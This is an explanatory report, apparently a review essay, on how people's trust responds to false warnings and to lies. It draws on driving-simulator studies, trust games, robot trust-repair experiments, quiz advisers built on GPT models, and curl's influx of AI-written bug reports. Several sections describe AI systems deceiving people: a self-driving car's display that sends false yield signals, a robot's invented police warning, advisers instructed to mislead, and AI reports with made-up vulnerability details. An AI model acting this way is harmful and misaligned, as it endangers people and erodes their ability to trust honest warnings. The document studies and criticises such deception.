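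These gains are small compared with the risk of a failed deception. A driver who sees a false signal that the self-driving car will yield may reasonably decide to turn into its path. The deception depends on the car correctly predicting that the driver will wait anyway. The model wrongly predicted drivers' strategies in about 17% of the recorded encounters. A real car could brake when it detected the driver turning, but its false signal would have caused the emergency.

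### What drivers did in the simulator

Liu and colleagues then tested the idea with 24 licensed drivers, aged 21 to 27, in a virtual reality driving simulator. Each made the left turn with no display on the self-driving car, with a display that was always truthful, and with one that followed the game and could be false. Only half of the drivers heard in advance that the display might give false information.

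Among the drivers who had heard nothing, the average gap between the vehicles was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 seconds with the truthful display and 3.40 seconds with the one that could deceive. The truthful display therefore produced nearly four-fifths of the improvement. The remaining 0.13 seconds is a small difference among 12 people, and practice could explain some of it if everyone drove the three versions in the same order.

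The researchers point out that for 6 of these 12 drivers, the gap grew from 2.92 seconds with the truthful display to 3.59 with the deceptive one. But judging from the group averages, it shrank from about 3.62 seconds to 3.21 for the other six. Singling out the drivers who improved makes the deception look more useful than it was for the whole group.

After each version, the drivers rated their trust in the display from 0 to 10. The table shows the averages.

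| Display | Drivers who had heard nothing | Drivers told that it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 8.25 | 5.17 |
| Could be false | 8.08 | 4.58 |

Knowing that deception was possible lowered trust by about three points, even when every signal was true. The deception itself made much less difference, and Liu and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to notice it. But they don't report how many signals in the deceptive version were false, and if only a few were, drivers had little chance to notice.

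The drivers who knew the display might deceive them were at least as safe as the other group. They left a larger gap with the truthful display and a similar gap with the deceptive one. But their extra caution meant that both vehicles took longer to get through the intersection than in the other group, and longer than with no display. A display that people distrust can slow traffic more than having no display, even if its information is always true.

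The experiment was small and covered a single type of encounter. The drivers were young, none of them could be hurt, and they had no chance to develop habits over months of driving. The display showed a car's intention rather than warning of a danger. Liu and colleagues present the work as theoretical exploration and say they are not advocating deception. Still, the loss of trust was large and affected honest signals.

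### Disclosed and concealed deception

An inflated risk score stops working once people know it is inflated. If a hospital told nurses that its sepsis system multiplied every risk by four, they could divide by four. An inflated claim about an alarm's reliability has the same weakness, because people who know the true figure have no reason to believe the false one. Inserting fictional guns into X-ray images can still work when screeners know about the practice, because they can't tell in advance whether a gun is real.

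But disclosure alone doesn't make deception harmless. Trust fell sharply among the drivers who were told that the display might be false. One likely reason the screeners reacted differently is that they learn the truth after each image, while the drivers never found out which signals to believe. The deceptions also had different purposes, since a fictional gun gives screeners practice at their job, while a false signal from a car is meant to influence a decision for which the driver needs accurate information. Nobody has tested these explanations by giving the same people both kinds of deception.

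Fictional threats also work because people learn they are fake before anyone acts on them. A screener can report a gun and read the message saying it was fictional within seconds, before anyone searches the passenger. A hospital could use invented patients to train nurses, but it couldn't safely attach a fictional sepsis alert to a real patient, because someone might start fluids before the message appeared. An unannounced test of Carnation's siren would put frightened people on the road. Where the correct response to a warning is costly or dangerous, a staged threat causes much of the same harm as a real false alarm.

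Concealed deception can be used more widely, and the simulator results suggest that people may not notice it. But the designer has to keep it secret from every user, and a former employee or a news report could reveal it. If that happens, people may also doubt honest warnings, including those from companies that never deceived anyone. With the self-driving cars, the designer would take that risk to gain about an eighth of a second over truthful signals. The drivers in the simulator knew only that deception was possible, and people who discover that a system has actually lied to them may react more strongly.

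## Trust after a lie compared with trust after a mistake

Someone who learns that a warning was false may also learn whether a sensor failed or a designer exaggerated the danger on purpose. The wasted time is the same either way, but the two discoveries should damage different kinds of trust. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) distinguish trust in competence, the belief that someone has the skills a job requires, from trust in integrity, the belief that they keep to acceptable principles, such as honesty.

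Kim and colleagues draw on earlier psychological research to explain why one lie may affect trust more than one mistake. People assume that a skilled person sometimes performs badly but that an unskilled person can't perform well, so they treat a success as strong evidence of skill and a single failure as weak evidence against it. They also assume that a dishonest person tells the truth when it suits them but that an honest person doesn't lie, so they treat a single lie as strong evidence of dishonesty and a truthful statement as only weak evidence of honesty.

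By this reasoning, a few accurate alerts can restore trust in a sepsis system after it raises a false alarm by mistake. Accurate alerts would do much less to restore trust in a system that someone had set up to exaggerate, because a dishonest designer would also want most of the alerts to be accurate.

### The same error by accident or on purpose

Kim and colleagues asked students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter said that, according to the applicant's references, she had filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had understated the income because she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it intentionally.

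In a pilot study, 71 students rated the applicant just before and just after the accusation. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to hire her fell from 5.28 to 3.26 when the error looked like ignorance and from 4.84 to 2.00 when it looked deliberate, a drop about 40% larger. Accusing her of ignorance also lowered ratings of her integrity by 1.8 points, and accusing her of a deliberate error lowered ratings of her competence by 1.9.

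In the first main experiment, 200 students also heard the applicant either apologize or deny the accusation, without knowing whether the accusation was true. An apology worked better when she was accused of ignorance, but a denial worked better when she was accused of acting intentionally. In the latter case, students rated her integrity at 4.39 after a denial and 2.73 after an apology. A company accused of rigging its warnings would therefore have a reason to deny it, at least until the evidence came out.

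The second experiment, with 444 students, added that evidence. After the interview, students read a ruling from the state accounting board that found the applicant either innocent or guilty. The table shows average ratings when the board found her guilty.

| Accusation | Her response | Integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance | False denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
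| Intent | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Intent | False denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

The first two rows come close to a direct comparison between a mistake and a lie. The accusation and the verdict were the same, but one applicant had admitted the error and the other had lied about it. The lie lowered the applicant's integrity rating by about two points and willingness to hire her by 1.4 points. It left her integrity rating as low as that of an applicant who had admitted understating the income on purpose.

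More surprisingly, students were almost as willing to hire an applicant who admitted a deliberate offense as one who admitted ignorance, although intent had mattered a lot in the pilot. The ruling may have obscured the difference, because it referred to "malfeasance" in every guilty case. The students were also judging a stranger in a short video, with nothing at stake for themselves. Still, the results suggest that covering up a faulty warning can damage trust more than the fault itself does.

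### Recovery after broken promises

Kim's students gave their ratings once, so the experiments can't show whether trust returns with time. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) followed 262 participants through seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return.

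The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even when they had kept their money, so everyone saw the same behavior.

For half of the participants, the partner also lied, promising in a handwritten note before each of the first two rounds to return $12. Before the third round, some participants in both halves received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time from then on. Others received an apology, both messages or neither.

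At first, the lies made participants more likely to pass their money. Among participants who got no message before the third round, 71% of those who had received the false notes passed their money in the first two rounds, compared with 45% of those who hadn't. The table shows what happened once the partner began to behave well. Its percentages are calculated from the average earnings in the paper, and the last two columns are projections of where passing would have settled if the partner had kept returning $9.

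| Message before round 3 | No lie, rounds 3–6 | Lie, rounds 3–6 | No lie, projected | Lie, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 86% | 47% | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% | 86% | 73% |

Good behavior alone repaired most of the damage to trust when the partner had been selfish but had not lied, but much less of it after a lie. Among people who got no further message, the fitted gap between the two groups was 36 percentage points by the sixth round.

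A new promise was also much less effective after a lie. In the third round, a promise raised passing by about 58 points among people whose partner hadn't lied, but by only about 7 points among those whose partner had. The apology alone made no clear difference in either group, but it was a weak one. The partner expressed regret for taking so much but didn't mention the lie or offer to pay anything back.

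Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception, but four rounds of good behavior are too few to establish this. The projected long-term gap is 37 points with a standard error of 17, so the true gap could be only a few points or nearly twice the estimate. There is much better evidence that trust recovered more slowly after deception within the experiment.

The experiment also compared a lie with selfishness, not with a mistake, since a partner who silently keeps $18 hasn't made an error. An honest mistake would probably harm trust less than selfishness does. The difference between a lie and a mistake would then be larger than the one in the table, but the experiment didn't test this. The lies also persuaded more people to pass their money and lose it, and some of the lasting distrust may have come from those losses.

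### Lies that increase trust

Maurice Schweitzer later challenged the idea that deception itself destroys trust. In *Prosocial lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) argue that earlier research had confused lying with selfishness, because nearly all the lies it studied benefited the liar. They tested prosocial lies, which are meant to benefit the person who hears them.

In the first experiment, a sender saw the result of a coin flip and reported it to a participant, who then guessed the result. A correct guess paid the sender $2 and the participant nothing. A wrong guess paid the sender $1.75 and the participant $1. A sender who lied therefore gave up 25 cents so that the participant would probably get $1. Participants then learned the payoffs and whether the sender had lied, and played a trust game with the same sender. When the sender had lied, 56% of participants passed their money, compared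 with 32% when the sender had told the truth.

But the honest sender had chosen to leave the participant with nothing. A later experiment with 312 people separated the effects of honesty and generosity by adding selfish liars and generous truth-tellers. Generosity increased trust, and lying made almost no difference. About 48% of participants trusted the generous liars and 47% the generous truth-tellers, while 24% trusted the selfish liars and 26% the selfish truth-tellers.

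These games measure whether people expect someone to treat them kindly, which Levine and Schweitzer call benevolence-based trust. A person who receives a warning must decide whether it is true, which depends more on integrity-based trust. The final experiment, with 457 people, measured both kinds of trust. Participants saw a partner's record over four coin flips. The partner had either lied every time to help the other player or told the truth every time.

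Some participants then played the trust game. Others played a new game, Rely-or-Verify, in which the partner stated whether the amount of money in a jar was odd or even. Relying on the claim paid the participant $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false, while checking it paid $1 in both cases. Someone who only wants to earn the most on average should therefore rely on the claim if it is more than two-thirds likely to be true.

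| Decision | Partner had told prosocial lies | Partner had been honest |
|---|---|---|
| Passed money in the trust game | 57% | 40% |
| Relied on the partner's claim | 37% | 57% |

The benefit of a kind lie therefore doesn't seem to extend to a source valued only for its accuracy. A nurse could believe that a hospital exaggerates sepsis alerts out of concern for patients and still check every alert before acting. The checking would cause the delay that the exaggeration was meant to prevent.

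However, participants didn't clearly trust the liars less than strangers. In a pilot study, only 31% of participants relied on the claim of a partner they knew nothing about. The lies seem to have removed the extra trust that partners gain from an honest record, without reducing trust below its starting point. This comparison is rough because the pilot used a different group of people.

The partner in Rely-or-Verify also earned more when a participant believed a false claim. People might rely more on a well-meaning liar who had nothing to gain. But the developer of a warning system usually gains from exaggerating, if only by avoiding blame.

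The coin game is also unusually favorable to liars because nobody would dispute that a dollar is better than nothing. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* describes later research in which Emma Levine and two colleagues found that well-meant lies can cause strong resentment when the benefit isn't clear-cut. The benefit of an exaggerated warning is seldom clear-cut. For example, a patient who agreed to an invasive test because of an inflated risk score might have preferred to skip the test and accept the true risk.

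### A robot's false police warning

The experiments so far involved lies told by people, but a machine's false statement may look more like a fault than a lie. Rogers, Webber and Howard tested a machine's lie in *Lying About Lying* (2023), with 341 participants online and 20 in person. In a driving simulation, participants had to rush a dying friend to the hospital. A robot assistant said it had detected police ahead, although there were none, and advised them to keep to the speed limit.

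When participants arrived, they asked why the information had been false and got one of five replies:

- a plain apology for deceiving them
- an emotional apology for deceiving them
- an apology explaining that the robot had lied because it expected them to drive recklessly
- the words "I am sorry", with no mention of deception
- no apology, only a statement that they had arrived

None of the replies fully restored trust, but the bare "I am sorry" restored the most. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the one with an explanation did best.

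A likely reason is that people who heard only "I am sorry" thought the robot had made a mistake. If so, the experiment compares a lie with an apparent mistake after the same false warning, and the lie reduced trust more. The evidence is indirect, because the replies also differed in length and tone. The experiment also covered only one trip, so it didn't test whether drivers would have followed the robot's next warning.

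The result gives developers an incentive to pass off a deliberate exaggeration as a glitch. Kim's second experiment shows the risk, since the applicant who falsely denied her error was trusted much less than the one who admitted it.

A laboratory experiment suggests that people apply the two kinds of trust to machines. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small humanoid robot's breach of trust significantly lowered participants' moral trust in it but not their trust in its performance. Technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants, and the fall in performance trust was close to significant, so the contrast may not be real.

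Repeated mistakes by robots can also do lasting damage to trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three violations, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that the violations in that experiment may have followed one another too quickly for trust to recover. But most warning systems make far more than three errors, so people's willingness to forgive a single mistake is only slightly reassuring.

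What a robot says afterward seems to help little. The University of Michigan School of Information's *study finds robots struggle repair broken human trust* describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood, who found that repair attempts had a statistically significant effect that was too small to be useful in practice. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than after simpler repair attempts. A developer who promises after a false alarm that it won't happen again is therefore taking a risk, because any realistic detector will produce more false alarms.

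The timing of an attempt to repair trust may matter more than its wording. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building when the attempt came after the robot's error than when it came during the error. If the same holds for warning systems, it would be better to correct a false alarm while it is still sounding.

A cleaner test would give people the same false warning from an AI system, tell half it was a mistake and half it was deliberate, and then record how they responded to later warnings. None of these robot experiments did that.

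### Developers' rules and the repeated game

An AI system could also tell well-meant lies that no designer planned. Rogers's dissertation, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (2024), notes that a robot that learns from people may copy their habit of lying when lying seems best. Developers of general-purpose AI systems have written rules against such lies.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. The rule covers white lies, as well as true statements selected or framed to create a false impression. Honesty isn't one of the document's absolute constraints, but it is close to one. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to mislead users by making false statements or withholding information that would affect their decisions, though explicit instructions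 could override this default within limits.

Under either rule, a model shouldn't overstate a patient's risk to get the patient to accept a test, though it could still recommend the test.

One argument for such strict rules is that an AI system talking with millions of people faces the same kind of choice about whether to lie over and over, and anyone who catches it lying can tell everyone else. A person who tells a friend a white lie risks one friendship. If each lie has an independent chance *q* of exposure, the chance that at least one of *n* lies is exposed is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. When *q* is one in a million, that chance is about 63% after a million lies and over 99% after five million.

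In the first two rounds of Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game, a partner who lied and made no later promise or apology would have earned about $4.60 more per round than one who was selfish but didn't lie. In the next four rounds, the liar would have earned about $1.90 less per round. At that rate, about five rounds of honest play would wipe out the profit from the lies. Lying was profitable for someone who could soon leave the game, but the operator of a warning channel usually can't leave.

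That game involved only people whose own partner had lied to them, while the argument about AI systems depends on how everyone else reacts. There is fairly good evidence that other people lose trust too. Levine and Schweitzer's participants only read about lies to other people, and they still relied less on the liar's claims. In the driving simulator, hearing that a self-driving car's display might be false lowered drivers' trust in honest signals. Suspicion may spread more easily with AI, because copies of a model tend to behave alike. A lie by one copy is therefore evidence about what the other copies tell people, whereas one doctor's lie gives a patient little reason to doubt a doctor at another hospital.

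Still, one exposed lie would not necessarily affect everyone's trust. The partner in Levine and Schweitzer's experiment lied at all four opportunities, which is much stronger evidence of a habit than one lie among millions of honest answers. Many users would never hear about a single incident, and others might assume it was a malfunction, as some drivers with the robot assistant probably did. The damage may also be partial. According to the projection, about half of Schweitzer's participants would have kept passing money to a partner who had lied to them twice.

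The argument is therefore stronger against a policy of lying than against an isolated lie. A designer who inflates risk scores is adopting a policy, because the same rule changes the warnings nurses receive about every patient. Once someone exposes the rule, people have good reason to doubt all those warnings, including the accurate ones.

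## Experiments in which an AI gives the advice or the warning

People can lose trust in a warning channel only if they find out that it was wrong. In many of the experiments so far, participants learned how each alarm or promise had turned out, which people often don't in real life. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when an AI adviser keeps making errors and people do or don't learn about them.

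### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants in the four experiments first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, logic, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that people in the first two experiments got only about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, correct or incorrect. After each conversation, the participant answered the question again.

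The first four conversations established the adviser's record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed one twice and an unhelpful one never. Every adviser took the participant's side in two of these conversations and the opposite side in the other two, so people couldn't judge it by whether it agreed with them. In the fifth, every adviser disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, which Jones and colleagues call feedback, and others never did.

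The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. "Model" means OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

| Experiment and adviser | Participant's answer to the final question | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: model | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
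| 2: model | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: model | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: model | Sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Sure and correct | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | Sure and correct | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: model | Sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the strictest test, because the researchers randomly decided who got feedback and the adviser had to talk people out of a correct answer in which they were, on average, 95% confident. With feedback, 67% gave in to a model with a helpful record and 21% to one with an unhelpful record. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The difference without feedback could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser. The results suggest that four straight errors did little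 or nothing to make people resist the model's advice when nobody pointed the errors out.

Switching was always a mistake in that experiment, so the 67% also shows a danger of well-earned trust. Four good answers from the AI, each confirmed as correct, led two-thirds of people to abandon their own correct answer to the fifth question.

People without feedback resisted some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But they don't seem to have concluded from their own disagreement that the adviser was unreliable. In the second experiment, participants rated the unhelpful model as wrong more often than the helpful one, but followed it just as readily.

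Feedback helped less when people were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61% switched to the model's answer after seeing it proved wrong four times, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Those participants rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They also thought the model was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have followed instructions to mislead them. The heavier penalty for lying may therefore not apply when people can't tell a lie from a mistake.

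Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The third experiment fits this conclusion less well than the others, because feedback lowered switching by 27 percentage points when the model's record was bad but raised it by 29 points when the record was good. In the other experiments, trust may have seemed unable to grow mainly because it was already high. In the first experiment, people with a helpful model were already switching 80% of the time in the first conversation where it disagreed with them.

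### Models compared with human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The decision-makers were 263 US adults recruited online, all of whom got feedback. Across the five conversations, they ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. A helpful record made a large difference for the model but almost none for the human advisers.

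These human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and they had to argue against their own first answer about half the time. Even when they defended the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of the model's. An experienced nurse or forecaster would probably do better.

The researchers told participants only that they were talking to "an advisor", so the label "AI" doesn't explain the result either. Nearly everyone who had talked to the model guessed that their advisor was an AI, but so did about half of those who had talked to a person. The model's advantage probably came largely from what it wrote, which was longer and used far more mathematics.

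### Errors that nobody discovers

Residents of Carnation soon learned that their dam siren had been a false alarm, because no wave came. Other false warnings are much harder to recognize. If a nurse starts antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, the drugs may have worked or the patient may never have had sepsis, so the recovery doesn't show whether the alert was right. People can keep following such warnings more than their accuracy justifies, and the more consistently they follow them, the fewer errors they discover. Residents of tornado-prone areas, who seem to perceive far fewer false alarms than official records show, may also somewhat overestimate the accuracy of their warnings.

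A lack of feedback can also make an accurate model less persuasive. In the third experiment, a model that had been right four times in a row persuaded far fewer people when they could not know its record. If the pattern holds in hospitals, telling nurses whether flagged patients had sepsis should increase compliance with an accurate alert system and reduce it with an inaccurate one. However, Jones and colleagues tested only immediate, authoritative feedback, while a diagnosis may arrive days later or remain in dispute.

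The percentages themselves transfer poorly to warnings. Participants answered quiz questions, faced no danger, won no prize for being right and lost nothing by changing their minds. Someone who evacuates a house or interrupts other work because of a false alarm has a stronger reason to remember it. The first three experiments used 671 psychology students at one US university, and every participant had only five short conversations with the adviser. An unhelpful model was also wrong every time, which made it much less accurate than most real detectors.

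Most alerts also come without an argument. The closest thing to an alert in these experiments was the one-line hint, which only stated an answer. In the third experiment, hints changed 17% of final answers, while conversations changed 42%. But feedback mattered in a similar way, since a bad record clearly made hints less influential only when people could see it. The effect of feedback is therefore more likely to apply to warnings than the high rates of persuasion are.

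When an AI states its confidence, people can learn from that too. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly judged whether an AI's answer was right. Their judgments improved over the trials in all four conditions, which differed in how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. This gives some reason to hope that people can adjust to a system whose risk scores tend to be too high or too low, if they see enough of them.

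### Adding false alarms to a driving task

None of these advisers sounded an alarm. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) varied false alarms directly. The researchers inserted beeps into dashcam videos by hand, so no AI was involved, but an AI in a car might support a similar task.

In the first experiment, 46 licensed drivers watched clips lasting one to five seconds and reported whether the hazard was on the left or the right. Every clip contained a hazard. In the block with warnings, a beep sounded in 80% of clips, starting anywhere from half a second before the hazard began to a tenth of a second after, so the system missed one hazard in five. Drivers still responded faster with a beep than without one, even when it came late, and they were right more than 90% of the time.

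The second experiment used 48 other drivers and added clips with no hazard, so beeps could be false. For half of the drivers, 80 of the 100 beeps were true. For the rest, only 50 of the 100 were true, which was no better than chance because half of the clips contained hazards. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps.

It made sense to ignore the worthless beeps, but the beeps that were 80% accurate were informative. Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers may react to the number of false alarms in a session rather than to the proportion of alarms that are false. Drivers in their study heard at least 20 false alarms, while those in several earlier simulator studies that found steadier compliance heard eight or fewer.

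The experiment didn't test that idea by varying the number and the share separately. It also can't show that false alarms alone removed the benefit, because hazards became less common and the task changed between the two experiments. Drivers now had to decide whether there was a hazard at all, and they responded much more slowly. They were also alert, had nothing else to do and could usually see the hazard themselves, so a distracted driver might gain more from the same beep.

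### When an AI gives a false positive

When an AI labels every case, its false positives don't interrupt anyone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments with this kind of AI and a fictional disease. Participants classified tissue images by whether dark or light cells were more common, so they could easily check the AI's suggestions by looking. The simulated AI's errors were all false positives for some participants and all false negatives for others. After 60 images, participants classified another 25 without help.

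The effects of false alarms and misses did not differ significantly in the second and third experiments, which involved 441 people. But in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms did more harm than misses. The results may differ because the gauge aid alerted people only when it detected a failure, which made its false alarms more noticeable than its misses. When an AI labels every image, both kinds of error appear as wrong labels.

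Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they had read that it was right 80% of the time. They also carried less of the AI's bias into their later decisions. A general notice about AI errors also reduced this carryover. But in the third experiment, people who had the notice and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

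Experience may protect people better than a notice does. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI annotations and once without. The table covers the scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm and shows how often the readers rated them as unremarkable with and without its annotations.

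| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Each level apparently had only three readers, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, the pattern is worrying given the quiz experiments. The people most likely to accept a false finding are also the least able to discover that it was false, so they may keep trusting the system for the wrong reason.

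Skilled readers can be skeptical of an AI and still end up with worse results. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared cases first read by an AI with cases first read by a human. The second reader had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen, and final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. The readers' extra skepticism didn't make up for the additional false alarms, and it led them to dismiss a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

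Many radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* considered the tool's false positives a major practical barrier in their ordinary work.

### Disaster warnings from governments and from AI

The public can't check a disaster warning the way a radiologist can check a scan, so the warning's source may matter more. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When both sources gave the same message, trust and the intention to take precautions rose further.

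When the two warnings conflicted, the regret people expected to feel mattered more, and they tended to follow the more severe warning. A less trusted source could therefore still determine what people do. If an AI warned of a severe flood and the government warned of a mild one, many residents might prepare for the severe one even though they trusted the government more.

Following the more alarming warning can be reasonable when precautions are easy to take, but an AI that exaggerates would then have more influence than an accurate one, at least at first. The experiments measured trust and intentions, so they can't show how long people would keep following the more alarming source after its warnings began to prove false.

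Adding an AI warning to a human one may also achieve less than officials expect. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*, surveyed 619 people in China who received warning messages from AI, experts or both. Each kind of message affected how people prepared for disasters, but the combined message had less effect than the other two added together. Bian and colleagues attribute this to information fatigue. A simpler explanation is that people already persuaded by one warning have little reason to change after a second. Both explanations are consistent with the finding that agreement between sources raises trust, because two warnings can have more effect than one without having twice the effect.

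The effect of AI warnings also varied substantially with people's education. Measuring only average public trust in AI warnings could therefore miss groups that largely ignore them.

*To run or not to run*, a 2025 conference abstract, proposed a more direct test that would compare the same mistake from an AI and from a person. In it, 420 people in a disaster-prone community would see a hurricane alert on social media from either an AI or a human, and some alerts would give a wrong shelter address that local people could easily recognize. The abstract predicted that the mistake would damage trust more when it came from the AI, but it reported no results. The design uses only one alert, so it would measure the first loss of trust, not a cry-wolf effect over many warnings.

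### Correct alerts that people misunderstand

A correct alert can also fail because the listener doesn't know what it refers to. This matters most when there is no time to explain. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested how well people understand shortened alerts. In the experiment, 114 people each monitored four simulated drones on a screen of 24 changing numbers. Three or four numbers became critical during each 17-second scene, and participants had to click on them. Before each scene, they read a briefing that covered either most or few of the coming problems.

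A voice assistant helped them. For one group, it named problems in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose, until its limited speaking time ran out. For the other group, it estimated what the listener already knew and left out words it judged unnecessary, so someone whose briefing had mentioned drone 3 might hear only "battery low".

People understood the short alerts well. By the end of the scene, they had clicked on a problem the alert could refer to 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for alerts that named the problem in full. They also clicked about half a second sooner after the start of a short alert than after the start of a full one. Overall, participants with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8% of problems, and those with the other assistant caught 78.5%.

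People missed problems mainly when one alert covered several. When an alert named one problem in full, people caught it 97% of the time. When "battery low" could refer to three critical batteries, they caught an average of 2.2 of them, or 73%. Some people probably found one low battery and thought they had dealt with the alert.

Naming everything in full did more harm in this task. The assistant that did so had used up its speaking time before the last problems appeared, so it announced none of them, and participants caught 47%. The adaptive assistant announced 83% of the late problems, and participants caught about 90%. The two assistants also chose different problems to announce, so Das and colleagues can't attribute the overall gain to shorter wording alone.

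Both assistants were always truthful, which probably made vague alerts easier to interpret. Someone who hears "battery low" and sees a normal battery will keep looking if the assistant has never been wrong. After many false alarms, the same person might assume this was another one and stop looking. They would then trust the system less, even though the alert was correct. Something similar could have happened with the chest sensors at UC Davis. A nurse who checked on a vague alarm and found nothing couldn't easily tell whether the sensor was wrong or had detected something the nurse couldn't see.

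## AI alerts in use: software flaws and school safety

Programmers can usually check whether a warning about a flaw in their code is right, but doing so can take several people hours. The most serious flaws are vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit. Outsiders have long reported these to the maintainers who look after a project's code, and many now use AI to find the flaws and write the reports. One of the fullest accounts of how maintainers have responded comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports the project receives.

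### How curl's reports got worse

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty that paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* covers the first five and a half years, in which the team confirmed 73 of 477 reports as vulnerabilities. Another 92 described ordinary bugs that didn't affect security. Most of the rest were so poor that the team could dismiss them within minutes.

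AI made bad bug reports look more credible. In December 2023, someone reported a serious memory error in curl, in good English and with a proposed fix. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, read the code three times without finding the error, then questioned the reporter, whose answers contained more made-up details. He closed the report that afternoon. He argues that a convincing false report does more harm than an obviously bad one because it takes longer to disprove.

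The table shows how the reports changed. Stenberg uses "AI slop" to mean incorrect reports that were clearly written by an AI. The late 2024 figures come from his weekly email of December 20, 2024, and the 2025 figures come from *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025).

| Period | Reports | Obvious AI slop | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | not counted | 15% |
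| December 2024 | about 2 a week | 7% | about 7% |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 a week | 20% | 5% |
| Spring 2026 | more than 1 a day | little | 15% to 16% |

Obvious slop explains only a small part of the fall in the confirmed share. Without it, the share in 2025 would have been about 6% instead of 5%. Stenberg suspects that AI also misled many of the other reporters, but less visibly. Earlier bounty hunters may also have found the easiest flaws.

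Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between 30 minutes and three hours each. At those rates, the team spent roughly 10 to 80 person-hours for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports were real, and 30 to 240 when only 5% were. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

The maintainers tried to change who sent the warnings rather than ignore a share of them, as many of Bliss's students did with their alarms. They had good reason to keep paying attention, since a missed vulnerability could affect many of curl's roughly 30 billion installations. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that payments would stop on January 31, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. He hoped this would remove the incentive to submit made-up flaws.

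Rejecting every report that involved AI would have been a mistake. In a weekly email from December 2025, Stenberg wrote that two of that week's six reports were clearly slop. But researchers had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to announce.

### When the reports improved

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by spring 2026, almost every report showed signs of AI, but slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed had returned to about 15% or 16%.

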